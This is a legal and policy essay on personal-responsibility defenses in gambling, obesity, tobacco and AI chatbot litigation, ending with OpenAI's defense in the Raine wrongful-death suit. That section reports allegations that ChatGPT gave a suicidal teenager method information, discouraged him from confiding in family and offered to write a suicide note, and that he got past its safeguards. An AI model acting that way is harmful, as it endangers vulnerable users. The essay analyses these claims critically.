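Harry Kakavas bet about A$1.5 billion at baccarat in Melbourne's Crown casino and lost A$20.5 million. Crown had attracted him with private flights and rebates on his losses, and he argued that it had exploited his gambling addiction. In *Kakavas v. Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2013), the High Court of Australia ruled unanimously for the casino. The judges thought Kakavas could look after his own interests because he had negotiated hard over his terms and had at times stayed away. They also required proof that Crown actually knew of a disability that prevented him from protecting those interests, not just that it should have known.

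The court was right that a man can have a gambling problem and still make decisions, but being able to bargain over a rebate doesn't show that he could stop gambling. Requiring actual knowledge also gives a casino a reason not to look closely at its best customers.

American gamblers have had little success in court either. In 2024 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit by Sam Antar, who said that BetMGM had kept offering him bonuses although it knew he was a compulsive gambler. The judge found that state law imposed no duty on casinos to protect him.

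More recent suits use the theories that worked against tobacco and social media companies. In April 2025, the city of Baltimore sued the sportsbooks FanDuel and DraftKings under its consumer protection law, accusing them of targeting problem gamblers with bonuses. In Louisiana, three bettors called the two companies' apps defective products in a proposed class action (Tupikova, 2026, *FanDuel and DraftKings Sued in Louisiana Over Betting App Design*). They argue, as others have about slot machines, that the design itself encourages compulsive play.

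The companies contest these claims. In July 2026, they asked a Philadelphia court to dismiss a suit by two gamblers who blame the companies for their addictions (Dawson, 2026, *FanDuel and DraftKings move to dismiss Philadelphia gambling addiction lawsuit*). They also say their apps have tools to help addicted gamblers slow down (CBS News, *Sports betting apps prod and entice fans*).

A proposed class action in Massachusetts makes the more serious accusation that DraftKings uses artificial intelligence to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then sends them promotions to make them bet more, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. The plaintiffs have not proved this. If they do, DraftKings could hardly rely on the kind of ignorance that protected Crown, because its own software would have selected these customers because they were vulnerable.

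## Why did American legislatures bar obesity lawsuits against food companies?

In 26 American states, people who blame food companies for their obesity mostly cannot take their case to a judge, unlike the gamblers suing DraftKings. This is because those states' legislatures have passed commonsense consumption acts, which bar or limit suits over weight gain, obesity and related illness. Most were a reaction to a suit that two teenagers brought against McDonald's.

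### Pelman v. McDonald's

In 2002 a New York lawyer, Samuel Hirsch, filed two suits over fast food. In the first, a 56-year-old man named Caesar Barber sued McDonald's and three other chains, but he soon withdrew. In the second, Ashley Pelman and Jazlyn Bradley said that eating at McDonald's as children had made them obese and ill. They wanted to represent all minors in New York State who had eaten its food. Two of their claims relied on consumer protection law, and the other three were tort claims:

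- McDonald's was negligent in selling food high in cholesterol, fat, salt and sugar.
- It failed to warn customers what was in the food and what a steady diet of it could do to them.
- It sold food that was physically and psychologically addictive.

Judge Robert Sweet dismissed the whole suit, *Pelman v. McDonald's Corporation*, in January 2003. He started from the principle that people who eat hamburgers should bear the consequences unless they are unaware of the dangers, and he wrote that "nobody is forced to eat at McDonalds" (Sweet, 2003). He rejected the first two tort claims because he found it common knowledge that fast food is full of fat, salt and sugar, and that too much of it is bad for you. The food was therefore no more dangerous than customers expected, which was the standard in comment i, the note about good butter, and customers would have learned nothing new from a warning.

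Sweet mentioned in a footnote that he had publicly favored legalizing drugs on the same principle, that people who understand a harmful substance should be free to buy it. But he also saw a weakness in comment i. McDonald's left out the sentence about good tobacco when it quoted the comment, and he thought this was probably because smokers had since won cases that the drafters did not foresee.

The plaintiffs came closest to succeeding with an argument they had left out of their complaint. They said McDonald's processed its food so heavily that customers could not know what they were eating. Chicken McNuggets had twice as much fat per ounce as a hamburger, although many people would expect chicken to have less. The argument resembles the reasoning in *Hon*, the beer case, because a person can know that burgers are fattening without knowing that McNuggets are worse.

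Common knowledge did not defeat the addiction claim, because researchers were still investigating whether fat and sugar together could cause cravings like an addict's. Judge Sweet noted that tobacco companies had lost cases when they had altered nicotine levels to cause addiction, even though everyone knew smoking was unhealthy. He still dismissed the claim as too vague, because the plaintiffs had not identified the addictive ingredient, described their symptoms of addiction, or said whether McDonald's had made its food addictive on purpose. The scientific uncertainty that kept addiction from being common knowledge also made it hard to prove.

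All three tort claims also had a problem with causation. The complaint did not say how often the plaintiffs had eaten at McDonald's, and many things besides fast food can make a person obese. Sweet mentioned a Wisconsin man who had eaten a Big Mac a day for about 30 years and was still slim.

The plaintiffs tried again without the addiction claim, and Sweet dismissed that version in September 2003. In 2005 an appeals court revived the consumer protection claims, which did not require proof that each plaintiff had relied on a false statement. The plaintiffs now argued that McDonald's advertising from 1985 to 2002 had misled people into thinking they could safely eat its food every day. In October 2010 another judge refused to let them sue as a class because the court would have to examine each child separately to decide whether the advertising had caused any harm (Pogue, 2010, *Pelman, et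 al v. McDonald's Corp., et al*). The remaining individual claims did not succeed either.

### How the acts work

By the end of 2006, 23 states had passed commonsense consumption acts. Pomeranz, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *State Preemption of Food and Nutrition Policies and Litigation*, count one in 2003, eleven in 2004, ten in 2005, one in 2006 and three more in 2012 and 2013. Louisiana passed the first in June 2003, after McDonald's had already won once in court.

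The National Restaurant Association was the main sponsor of the campaign for these laws. Its president said the *Pelman* suit gave the word "frivolous" a bad name, according to PizzaMarketplace's *Case Dismissed* (2003). The Center for Consumer Freedom, which received funding from restaurants and food companies, also campaigned for the state acts. Carpenter and Tello-Trillo (2015) report in *Do ‘Cheeseburger Bills’ Work?* that Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, lobbied for a federal version. Altria also had an interest in food because it owned Kraft.

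The federal bill passed the House of Representatives in 2004 and 2005 but died in the Senate both times. At a Senate hearing on a similar bill, one senator worried that even unfounded suits could cost a company huge sums and lower its stock price, but insisted that Congress must not give immunity for deception.

Many of the state acts use nearly the same wording. In January 2004, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of state legislators and businesses, approved a model bill called the *Commonsense Consumption Act*. It protects everyone from manufacturers to advertisers against claims "arising out of weight gain, obesity" or a related health condition. A person can still sue if a company broke the rules on adulterated or mislabeled food, or if it knowingly and willfully broke another law on selling or advertising food. In either case, the violation must have caused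 the injury.

Brown divides the acts into 17 broad ones and nine narrow ones. Missouri's broad act rules out liability "under any state law" for claims arising out of obesity, and Texas's is similar. Louisiana's narrow act covers only claims for personal injury or wrongful death. If a state sued a snack company under its consumer protection law, arguing that false health claims made people obese and raised the state's medical costs, an act like Louisiana's would probably allow the suit, because the state is not suing over an injury of its own. Under an act like Missouri's, the suit would have to fit one of the exceptions.

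The exceptions can be hard to use. In most American civil suits, the plaintiff can file a fairly short description of the claim and then obtain documents and testimony from the other side through discovery. At least ten states' acts require more detail at the start. Under the model bill, a plaintiff who alleges a willful violation must state specific facts suggesting that the company meant to deceive or injure consumers, or knew that it was injuring them. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, discovery stops until the judge decides.

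One reason for this rule is that discovery is expensive, and a company may settle a weak suit to avoid it. The model bill lets a judge allow limited discovery to preserve evidence or prevent unfairness, but plaintiffs generally have to describe what the company knew without having seen its files. A similar rule might have ended some smokers' suits before anyone saw the tobacco companies' internal documents.

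### Deciding responsibility in advance

In its act, Colorado's legislature attributed obesity to "poor choices that are habitually made by those individuals". This combines a claim about the cause of obesity with a judgment about who should pay for it. Legislatures are entitled to decide who pays, as they did with workers' compensation. But whether poor choices caused a particular girl's diabetes is a question of fact, and a general statement about obese people doesn't settle it, even if it is true of most of them.

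The acts also protect companies more than assumption of risk or the common knowledge rule does. Under a broad act, a claim over weight gain can fail even if neither the plaintiff nor the public knew of the danger, and the plaintiff's age makes no difference. Of the five conditions, only fair dealing still matters much, through the exceptions for claims against companies that break the law.

A defender could reply that legislatures are better than juries at dealing with a problem that has so many causes, because they can hear from nutritionists as well as restaurant owners, and voters can replace them. ALEC similarly says its model bill would keep lawsuits from usurping the work of legislatures and regulators. This argument is less convincing because some of the legislatures also limited what local governments could do. Pomeranz and colleagues found that eleven of the 26 states had stopped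 them from adopting certain food policies, such as requiring nutrition labels on menus or restricting toys in children's meals.

A legislature can also correct its mistakes, as California's did when it repealed its immunity for tobacco companies after ten years. But lawsuits are one of the main ways evidence about a company's conduct comes out, so a legislature that bars them is less likely to learn that it was wrong.

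### Did the acts change what people ate?

Supporters hoped the acts would encourage people to take more responsibility for their weight. In theory, someone who cannot sue over an illness has more reason to avoid it. Carpenter and Tello-Trillo tested this with data from 2000 to 2012, mostly from a large annual telephone survey of American adults. They compared changes in people's answers after a state passed an act with changes over the same years in states without one, and adjusted for other policies such as soda taxes.

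After an act passed, obese people were 4 percentage points more likely to say they were trying to lose weight. Those with a body mass index above 40 reported eating about a quarter of a serving more fruit and vegetables a day. The acts had no measurable effect on exercise or weight, and the survey was large enough to rule out a change in average weight of more than 0.2 percent. McDonald's came to own more restaurants directly and to have fewer franchises.

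Carpenter and Tello-Trillo took the results on dieting and vegetables as support for the theory. But the finding on attempts to lose weight came from only a few years and some of the states, and it lost statistical significance under a stricter test. The explanation is also doubtful because it requires people to have believed they could sue a restaurant over their weight, and then to have learned that they no longer could. Carpenter and Tello-Trillo suggest that public debate about the bills may instead have reminded heavy people that others held them responsible for their weight.

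The findings on weight count against the strongest claims on both sides. The acts did not make people thinner, but there is also no sign that protecting companies from lawsuits made people fatter, at least in the first few years.

### Choice and the food supply

The best argument for the acts is about causation, and it doesn't assume that obese people are weak-willed. A cheeseburger does almost no harm by itself. Whether it contributes to obesity depends on what else a person eats, how much she exercises and what genes she has, and the restaurant controls none of these. McDonald's warned that if the *Pelman* plaintiffs won, bakeries, pizza parlors and even mothers cooking at home could be sued next. Judge Sweet doubted that these cooks and businesses were in the same position as a company serving identical processed food around the world, but he worried about thousands of "McLawsuits".

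Opponents of the acts answer that the courts were already handling obesity suits adequately. No American had won one, so the companies did not seem to need immunity. But a company can spend a lot defending a suit even if it wins, and McDonald's was still defending *Pelman* after eight years.

The critics' strongest evidence is how quickly people gained weight. According to figures in the *Pelman* complaint, 5 percent of American adolescents were overweight in 1980 and 14 percent were in 1999. Teenagers' willpower is unlikely to have declined that much in 19 years. Individual choices may explain why one teenager is heavier than another, but they do not easily explain why the share who were overweight nearly tripled. The food available to teenagers had changed, and fast food had become cheaper relative to other food.

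A defender can accept this and still say that people freely chose the cheaper food. Changes in the food supply are therefore a better argument for regulation than for damages, which usually require a particular company to have wronged a particular person. Freedom of choice would be harder to use as a defense in a case like one Carpenter and Tello-Trillo mention from Brazil. In 2010 a court there ordered McDonald's to pay $17,500 to a restaurant manager who had gained 65 pounds in 12 years. He said the company's inspectors had required him to eat the food to check its quality.

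### Is food addictive?

If some foods are addictive, the companies' appeal to free choice is weaker. Brown argues that some are, and that states should amend their acts to allow claims over food addiction. He points to "hyper-palatable" foods, which combine fat, sugar, salt and carbohydrates in amounts not found in nature. These foods can strongly activate the brain's reward system, as addictive drugs do. He also cites an experiment in which most rats preferred sweetened water to cocaine.

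This evidence is suggestive, but the rats' preference for sweetness does not show that they had lost control over how much they consumed. The American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders does not list food addiction as a diagnosis, and a review that Brown cites calls the idea "highly controversial". Some researchers prefer the term "eating addiction" because nobody has found an ingredient in food that acts as nicotine does in cigarettes. They compare the problem to compulsive gambling.

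That disagreement could matter in court because Sweet wanted to know which ingredient was addictive, and a plaintiff with an eating addiction might be unable to name one. She could instead argue, as the bettors in Louisiana do about gambling apps, that the product's overall design encourages compulsive use.

Food addiction would also explain only some obesity. In one study that Brown cites, 24.9 percent of overweight and obese people met the researchers' criteria for it, compared with 11.1 percent of people of normal weight. On these figures, most plaintiffs could not argue that they were addicted to food. A minority might be able to, but a broad act can stop them from suing on that ground.

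### The suits over ultra-processed food

More recent suits concern ultra-processed foods, which manufacturers make by breaking down ordinary ingredients and recombining them with additives. In *Martinez v. Kraft Heinz*, a young man who developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease at 16 sued eleven manufacturers in Pennsylvania, which has no commonsense consumption act. He said the companies had made their products addictive and marketed them to children.

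A federal judge dismissed the case in August 2025 because the complaint did not say how much of each company's food the plaintiff had eaten, how often or when. *Pelman* had failed partly for the same reason 22 years earlier. In September the plaintiff asked to file an amended complaint.

*The “Food Wars” and the Courts, Part II*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law at Harvard, reports that the same law firm filed another suit in March 2026, *Ford v. Kraft Heinz*, for a 14-year-old with diabetes. The 321-page complaint describes how often the plaintiff ate particular products. At the time of the report, the judge had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead. The added detail may solve the problem of vagueness, but it could also help the companies, since a list of everything a teenager ate shows how many other foods might have contributed to the disease.

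San Francisco took a different approach in December 2025, when it sued ten companies, including Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and Nestlé, under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the San Francisco City Attorney (2025), executives from Kraft and Pillsbury warned the heads of the largest food companies at a 1999 meeting that their products were causing a public health disaster comparable to tobacco. The city wants the court to stop deceptive marketing and impose penalties that would help cover health care costs. The allegations have not gone to trial.

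The city does not have to prove what any resident ate or why. It accuses the companies of misleading the public and harming the community as a whole, so they cannot defeat the suit by showing that one teenager knew chips were unhealthy. They also cannot argue that the city assumed the risk, because the city is not a consumer of the food. Its taxpayers pay part of the medical bills whether or not they eat ultra-processed food.

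The companies can still invoke consumer choice by arguing that no reasonable person believes candy is healthy, which would make common knowledge relevant again to whether their marketing was deceptive. They can also argue that the city's costs result from residents' own decisions about what to eat. To answer this, the city needs to show that the companies did something wrong beyond selling food that people eat too much of.

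San Francisco could sue in this way partly because California has no commonsense consumption act. Nine of the 26 acts expressly bar any government body from bringing such suits, and Michigan's act bars local governments from doing so.

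## Who paid for smokers' rights and consumer freedom campaigns?

The Center for Consumer Freedom, which campaigned for the obesity acts, started out with money from Philip Morris. It was one of several groups that argued, on behalf of consumers, that adults should be free to smoke, drink and eat as they like. Tobacco companies funded many of these groups.

Pamela Mejia and colleagues studied news coverage of the tobacco industry from 1966 to 1991 and concluded that the industry was using the language of personal responsibility in public before Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, according to Corporations and Health Watch's *Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage of the Tobacco Industry* (2014). Americans tend to associate that language with Reagan. By the mid-1980s it dominated the industry's public arguments, and the companies' lawyers were testing it on mock jurors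 around the same time.

The companies seldom used the words "personal responsibility". Friedman and colleagues found that they preferred "freedom of choice", which could also imply that smokers were to blame for their illnesses. That gave the companies a reason to let other people make the public case. A smoker who says he knows the risks and wants to be left alone is defending his freedom, but a cigarette company that says this about him sounds as if it is preparing to defend a lawsuit.

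### Forest

The British group Forest (Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco) dates from 1979. Forest says its founder, Sir Christopher Foxley-Norris, set it up after being told to put out his pipe at Reading station. Tobacco Tactics' *History of Forest*, part of a University of Bath website critical of the industry, gives another account based on company files, though both may be true. In 1978 Foxley-Norris, who had retired from the Royal Air Force, wrote to British American Tobacco (BAT) looking for a paid job running a smokers' association. BAT staff told him that the industry had been thinking about such a body for some time.

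Tobacco companies paid Forest's start-up costs, and Foxley-Norris hoped that members would eventually pay for the rest. But an advertising campaign and a recruitment drive among tobacco workers both failed, leaving Forest with hardly any members. The companies agreed to keep funding it if it restructured and replaced its chief executive. Their trade body, the Tobacco Advisory Council, planned to have a public relations agency write the job description for the new director. The agency prepared questions and answers that set out Forest's position on important issues. In August 1981 the council's public relations committee agreed that Forest needed considerable independence, but noted that the industry would ultimately control it through its funding.

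Forest could say things that the companies could not. Its director's report for 1985 described its strength as the ability to comment "without the inhibitions of product liability and commercial criteria". A 1983 document had set out a role for it as "an aggressive and intemperate adversary", which it played for a while. In 1995, after the *British Medical Journal* published research showing that smokers in their thirties and forties had five times as many heart attacks as non-smokers, Forest accused the doctors of "verbal terrorism". If smokers are entitled to accept a risk because they understand it, a group that defends them should want them to hear how large it is, though Forest may have thought the research was wrong.

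Forest has been fairly open about who funds it. In January 2000 its director, Simon Clark, told a committee of MPs that the tobacco industry provided 96 percent of its £250,000 budget. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Forest*, the group's income rose from £175,000 in 2010 to £346,000 in 2012, when the government was consulting the public on plain packaging for cigarettes. About £330,000 of the 2012 total came from tobacco companies. Forest said that 235,000 people had signed its petition against plain packaging, though critics questioned whether all the signatures were genuine.

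Forest was less open about a petition in 2011. The television chef Antony Worrall Thompson used the government's petitions website to ask for a review of the ban on smoking in pubs and clubs. Clark had asked him to do it, but the petition page did not mention Forest or that Worrall Thompson was its patron.

### The National Smokers Alliance and a secret coalition

Tobacco Tactics, drawing partly on Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone's research in company documents, reports that the industry has created or planned smokers' rights groups like Forest in at least 26 countries since 1979. The groups typically tried to keep the dangers of secondhand smoke in dispute and to shift the debate from the companies to smokers.

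Burson-Marsteller, a public relations firm working for Philip Morris, created the American version, the National Smokers Alliance, in 1993. The alliance operated nationally from 1994 to 1999. It opposed smoking restrictions and higher tobacco taxes, and presented itself as a grassroots movement of adult smokers. One of its best-known members, the talk show host Morton Downey Jr., quit and turned against smoking after learning in 1996 that he had lung cancer.

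The alliance's head, W. Thomas Humber, transferred several million dollars of its money to help set up the Center for Individual Freedom, founded in 1998. The center has since fought efforts to make political organizations like itself reveal their donors.

Apollonio and Bero (2007) explain in *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* that groups like the alliance had limited value because researchers and journalists quickly exposed their funding. Politicians also discount a group that would obviously protest whether or not the public agreed with it. The companies could hardly speak for themselves either, because 76 percent of Americans in a 1999 poll did not trust them to do the right thing if a product had a serious safety problem.

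In June 1994, when one federal agency was preparing to regulate tobacco as a drug and another wanted to restrict smoking at work, R.J. Reynolds ran a newspaper advertisement in which a man standing by a pickup truck said he was a smoker, "not a moaner or a whiner", and wanted the government off his back. In October a public relations firm proposed building a coalition around the slogan, called Get Government Off Our Back.

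The coalition's first members were mostly tobacco growers and distributors in North Carolina. By 1995 they were gone from the list, and 39 national organizations had taken their place, including the National Rifle Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and ALEC, which later approved the model obesity act. At least 18 of the 39 had received tobacco money, and three more had grown out of groups that had. One member, Citizens for a Sound Economy, received an estimated $400,000 from the industry in 1994 alone.

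In March 1995 the coalition organized rallies against regulation in 12 states. A Florida state senator agreed to speak at one after a conversation that, according to a company document, included "no mention of tobacco". People from the member groups signed opinion articles that R.J. Reynolds had written. In its literature, the coalition attributed its start to civic groups forming across the country in response to government waste, and did not mention the company.

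Some people did join the coalition without being recruited, and state legislators signed its resolution against new regulation. Apollonio and Bero call the campaign an unqualified success for R.J. Reynolds, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports, as they partly acknowledge. They relied on about 200 documents and did not interview the policymakers involved. The House passed a freeze on new federal regulations whose wording nearly matched the coalition's resolution, but Apollonio and Bero found nothing to show whether that was deliberate, and Republicans had campaigned on cutting regulation anyway.

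### From Guest Choice to Consumer Freedom

Richard Berman, a lawyer and former lobbyist, founded the Guest Choice Network in 1995 with $600,000 from Philip Morris. The company wanted allies in the restaurant business, where it was fighting smoking bans. A restaurant owner worried about losing customers was a more sympathetic opponent of a ban than a cigarette company. SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry front groups* quotes Philip Morris documents that describe another hospitality project as a way to "get our foot in the door" and to communicate about smoking in public places.

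The network later became the Center for Consumer Freedom and broadened its work to food, alcohol and meat. It hardly had to change its "guest choice" argument, which applied as easily to food as to cigarettes. It opposed obesity lawsuits and attacked animal welfare groups, and its sister projects tracked the finances of other nonprofit organizations.

The center has acknowledged support from restaurants and food companies but has generally declined to name them. It has said that its donors want anonymity because some activists use violence and harassment. A few animal rights activists have attacked companies, so this is a real concern for some donors. But because the donors are anonymous, a reader who sees an advertisement defending consumers' right to eat what they want can't tell which company paid for it.

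The organization, now called the Center for Organizational Research and Education, is much smaller than its reputation suggests. In 2023, the year Berman retired, it took in $206,000 and spent $679,000.

### Does the funding discredit the argument?

Who funded the campaigns doesn't settle whether their arguments are right, though critics often treat it as if it does. Clark, for example, objects to a law that will eventually ban tobacco sales to everyone born after a certain date. He told Tobacco Reporter, a trade magazine, that one day a 40-year-old will be able to buy cigarettes while someone born a few days later cannot. Anyone can judge whether this is unfair without knowing who pays Clark's salary.

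Funding matters more when a group asks people to trust its facts, because readers who know about its donors have good reason to check them. In late 2014 Forest ran online advertisements suggesting that plain packaging had failed in Australia. Clark wrote that smoking among young people there had risen by 36 percent between 2010 and 2013. The figures were 2.5 and 3.4 percent of those aged 12 to 17, and the agency that produced them said the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

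Critics of the industry deserve the same scrutiny. Apollonio and Bero's funding came from the American Legacy Foundation, which the 1998 tobacco settlement created to campaign against smoking, and from a research institute that grew out of a lawsuit by flight attendants against tobacco companies. They disclosed this funding, and others can check their account against the R.J. Reynolds records they quote.

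The money also does not show that the people who took it were insincere. Clark has never smoked, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Simon Clark*, so he is not defending a habit of his own. Two of his predecessors came to Forest from free-market and libertarian groups. Tobacco Tactics' *Adam Smith Institute* reports that the institute, a London think tank, has admitted taking money from "a couple" of tobacco companies in the past. But when an anti-smoking charity saw the industry's hand in a 2012 report against plain packaging, the institute answered that it had commissioned the report itself because it reflected the institute's ideology.

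The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a clearer case, since it had defended unpopular freedoms for decades before Philip Morris gave it money. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* quotes a letter from an ACLU official describing a 1988 grant of $75,000 a year for three years for work on civil liberties in the workplace. The ACLU lobbied for laws against refusing to hire smokers, but its belief that employers should not control what people do at home did not depend on tobacco money.

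The companies could choose which sincere people got an office and an advertising budget. They had good reason to fund a libertarian who opposed cigarette taxes, and less reason to fund an equally sincere libertarian who thought smokers should be free to sue for fraud. The public therefore heard more from people whose views suited the companies than it would have otherwise, even if nobody lied about what they believed.

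Many people held the view without being paid. FORCES, another smokers' rights group, disliked the large manufacturers so much that it spoke of keeping champagne ready for the day they collapsed. In *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, a focus group study, several smokers insisted that they alone were responsible. One said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." In another group, a woman said smoking had been her own choice, and a man replied that she couldn't have chosen responsibly because "you didn't know what you were smoking".

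### Who speaks for smokers?

The groups' funding is stronger evidence against their claim to represent consumers. Forest calls itself "the voice and friend of the smoker", but it gave up on raising money from smokers within a few years.

Forest replies that tobacco companies neither appoint its staff nor direct its work. It points out that in 2001 it lost one company's funding by campaigning against Customs and Excise, the British tax authority that policed cigarette smuggling. This shows that Forest was willing to annoy a donor, but also that it could lose funding by doing so, as the council's committee had expected twenty years earlier.

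A better defense is that few advocacy groups are funded mainly by their members. Apollonio and Bero cite a survey in which nearly 90 percent of such groups said they depended mainly on outside patrons. Homeless people don't fund the charities that speak for them, for example, and people don't generally think less of those charities for it.

But a patron is a problem if its interests conflict with those of the people the group represents. Smokers and cigarette companies both want lower tobacco taxes and more places to smoke. Their interests are opposed when a company hides how addictive its product is, or sells worried smokers a light cigarette that is no safer. Ordinary consumer associations spend much of their time criticizing manufacturers. Since most American smokers want to quit, a group that spoke for them would presumably ask cigarette companies why their product makes that so difficult,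 but it is badly placed to do so if those companies provide 95 percent of its income.

Forest can fairly say that it represents the smokers who enjoy smoking and don't want to stop. There are many of them, and health officials don't always treat them with much respect. Forest also argues that its opponents have funders of their own. In June 2018 its Brussels branch published a report identifying 24 organizations that lobbied there for stricter tobacco rules, with 94 lobbyists and a combined budget of €5 million to €6 million. The branch complained that the European Commission was using taxpayers' money to fund groups that promoted the Commission's own policies. "Far from David vs Goliath, it's Goliath vs Goliath," its director said, according to Tobacco Reporter's *The lobbying circuit* (2018). The complaint about public spending is reasonable, but it doesn't make Forest more representative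 of smokers, because the health groups don't claim to speak for them.

### Forest and the generational ban

Forest is still active but has fewer donors than it once had. In a November 2024 interview with Tobacco Reporter (2024), Clark said that Philip Morris had made its last donation in 1997 and that BAT had withdrawn three or four years before the interview, which left Imperial and Japan Tobacco. Forest continued to list BAT as a supporter on its website until February 2024. It now says there only that most of its money comes from "UK-based tobacco companies", without naming them.

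In 2025 Forest worked mainly against the Tobacco and Vapes Bill, which contained the generational ban. It commissioned two opinion surveys and sponsored a panel, "The Politics of Prohibition: The Fight for Choice", at the conference of Reform UK, a right-wing party, as The Lead's *Reform Watch* reports. Haynes's *Nigel Farage's Platform for Big Tobacco, Climate Denial and Crypto Firms* reports that Japan Tobacco sponsored another panel there. In October Forest held an event at the Conservative conference with the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, as Forest announced in its *News and Events* (2025).

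Forest told the government that year that adults must be allowed to make an informed choice "regardless of the evident risks". But in February 2026 it wrote to members of the House of Lords to argue for raising the age of sale from 18 to 21 instead of adopting the ban. This was probably a sensible compromise for a group that expected to lose, but it gave up, for people aged 18 to 20, the principle that an adult who knows the risks should be free to smoke.

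The bill became law in 2026. Winwood (2026) explains in *The young people who won't stop smoking* that from January 2027 nobody born on or after January 1, 2009 will ever be able to buy tobacco legally in Britain. He also describes newer advocates for cigarettes, TikTok influencers who present smoking as chic. An American anti-smoking charity alleges that tobacco companies are behind such campaigns, which would make their funding harder to see than Forest's has ever been.

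## Does accepting terms of service shift responsibility for harm from AI chatbots?

Cigarette companies had no contract with smokers, so they had to infer consent from old newspapers, relatives' testimony and the smokers' own purchases. A chatbot company can point to an agreement with its users. Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts the terms of service of its maker, OpenAI, and in November 2025 OpenAI cited those terms in its defense against a lawsuit over a sixteen-year-old's suicide.

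### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. They allege that after Adam described suicidal thoughts, the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to write a suicide note.

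In its answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Carrier Management, 2025). The company said Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

The company added that if anything had caused the harm, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", in wording quoted by Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says Boy's Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*. It relied on several of its terms and policies:

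- Users under 18 need a parent's permission, which OpenAI said Adam did not have.
- Users may not bypass the safety measures, which it said he did, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.
- Users may not use ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", a rule quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.
- Users agree not to rely on its output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". TechSpot's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* describes this as part of a provision on liability.

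OpenAI's published terms also cap the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Under that cap, a subscriber who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He also said that the company had rushed the model to market without full testing, had twice changed its rules so that the model would discuss self-harm, and had no explanation for Adam's last hours. The parents accept that ChatGPT sometimes gave their son a hotline number, but say he got past the warnings easily. OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint used selected parts of the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts.

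The hotline referrals are OpenAI's best evidence, because they show that ChatGPT repeatedly gave Adam good advice. How much they excuse depends on the rest of the conversations. If ChatGPT also helped him plan his death, as the family alleges, the referrals do not excuse that help.

### What each argument has to prove

OpenAI's answer combines several arguments that people easily confuse. The table gives their main requirements under California law.

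| Argument | What someone has to prove | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | OpenAI: the user made a binding contract giving up the claim, and the law allows it | No damages, or only the capped amount |
| Misuse | OpenAI: the use was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably foresee it, and it was the sole cause | No liability for a defective product |
| Assumption of risk | OpenAI: the user knew the particular danger and chose to face it | Usually a reduction in damages |
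| Comparative fault | OpenAI: the user was careless and this contributed to the harm | Damages fall by the user's share |
| No causation | The family: ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the death | If they fail to prove it, no damages |

Only waiver depends directly on the contract. A user can break a rule in the terms without misusing the product in the legal sense if the company could foresee the violation, as with Instagram's age limit. OpenAI can hardly claim it could not foresee a teenager discussing suicide with ChatGPT, since it designed the product to respond to such conversations with referrals. Its claim that Adam bypassed the safeguards is stronger, but if he did so as easily as his parents say, that is also evidence that the safeguards were weak.

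According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the family alleges that OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations and had programmed ChatGPT to refuse some requests that infringed copyright. If this is right, the company could have enforced its ban on self-harm through the product's design instead of relying on a suicidal boy to obey it.

Assumption of risk fits the case poorly. Adam knew that suicide would kill him, but the defense would require him to have accepted the danger that talking to ChatGPT would make him more likely to kill himself. The reported terms don't describe that danger. Comparative fault is also hard to apply, because some courts refuse to reduce damages for a suicide when the defendant, such as a psychiatric hospital, had a duty to prevent it.

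Causation is the most serious difficulty for the family. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died by suicide even if ChatGPT had never existed. This helps OpenAI on causation, but the estimate also shows how foreseeable such conversations are.

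OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that church counselors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to professionals. The Raines' best answer is that they accuse OpenAI of encouraging their son's suicide, which is worse than failing to prevent it.

### When a click binds

American courts generally enforce online terms if the website showed them clearly and the user took an action that plainly signaled agreement. Ticking a box beside the words "I agree" is usually enough. Courts usually refuse to enforce terms that appear only as a link at the bottom of the page, as a federal appeals court did in *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014). In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the same court refused to enforce terms that a website had mentioned in tiny gray type near a "continue" button.

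Users can accept terms of service without reading them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. Reading its terms at a normal speed would have taken at least 15 minutes, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93 percent agreed. The terms required users to give up their first-born child as payment and allowed the company to share their data with employers and the National Security Agency. About 98 percent of the students missed these clauses.

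The students had little at stake, and people might read more carefully before buying a house, but opening a ChatGPT account is much more like joining a social network.

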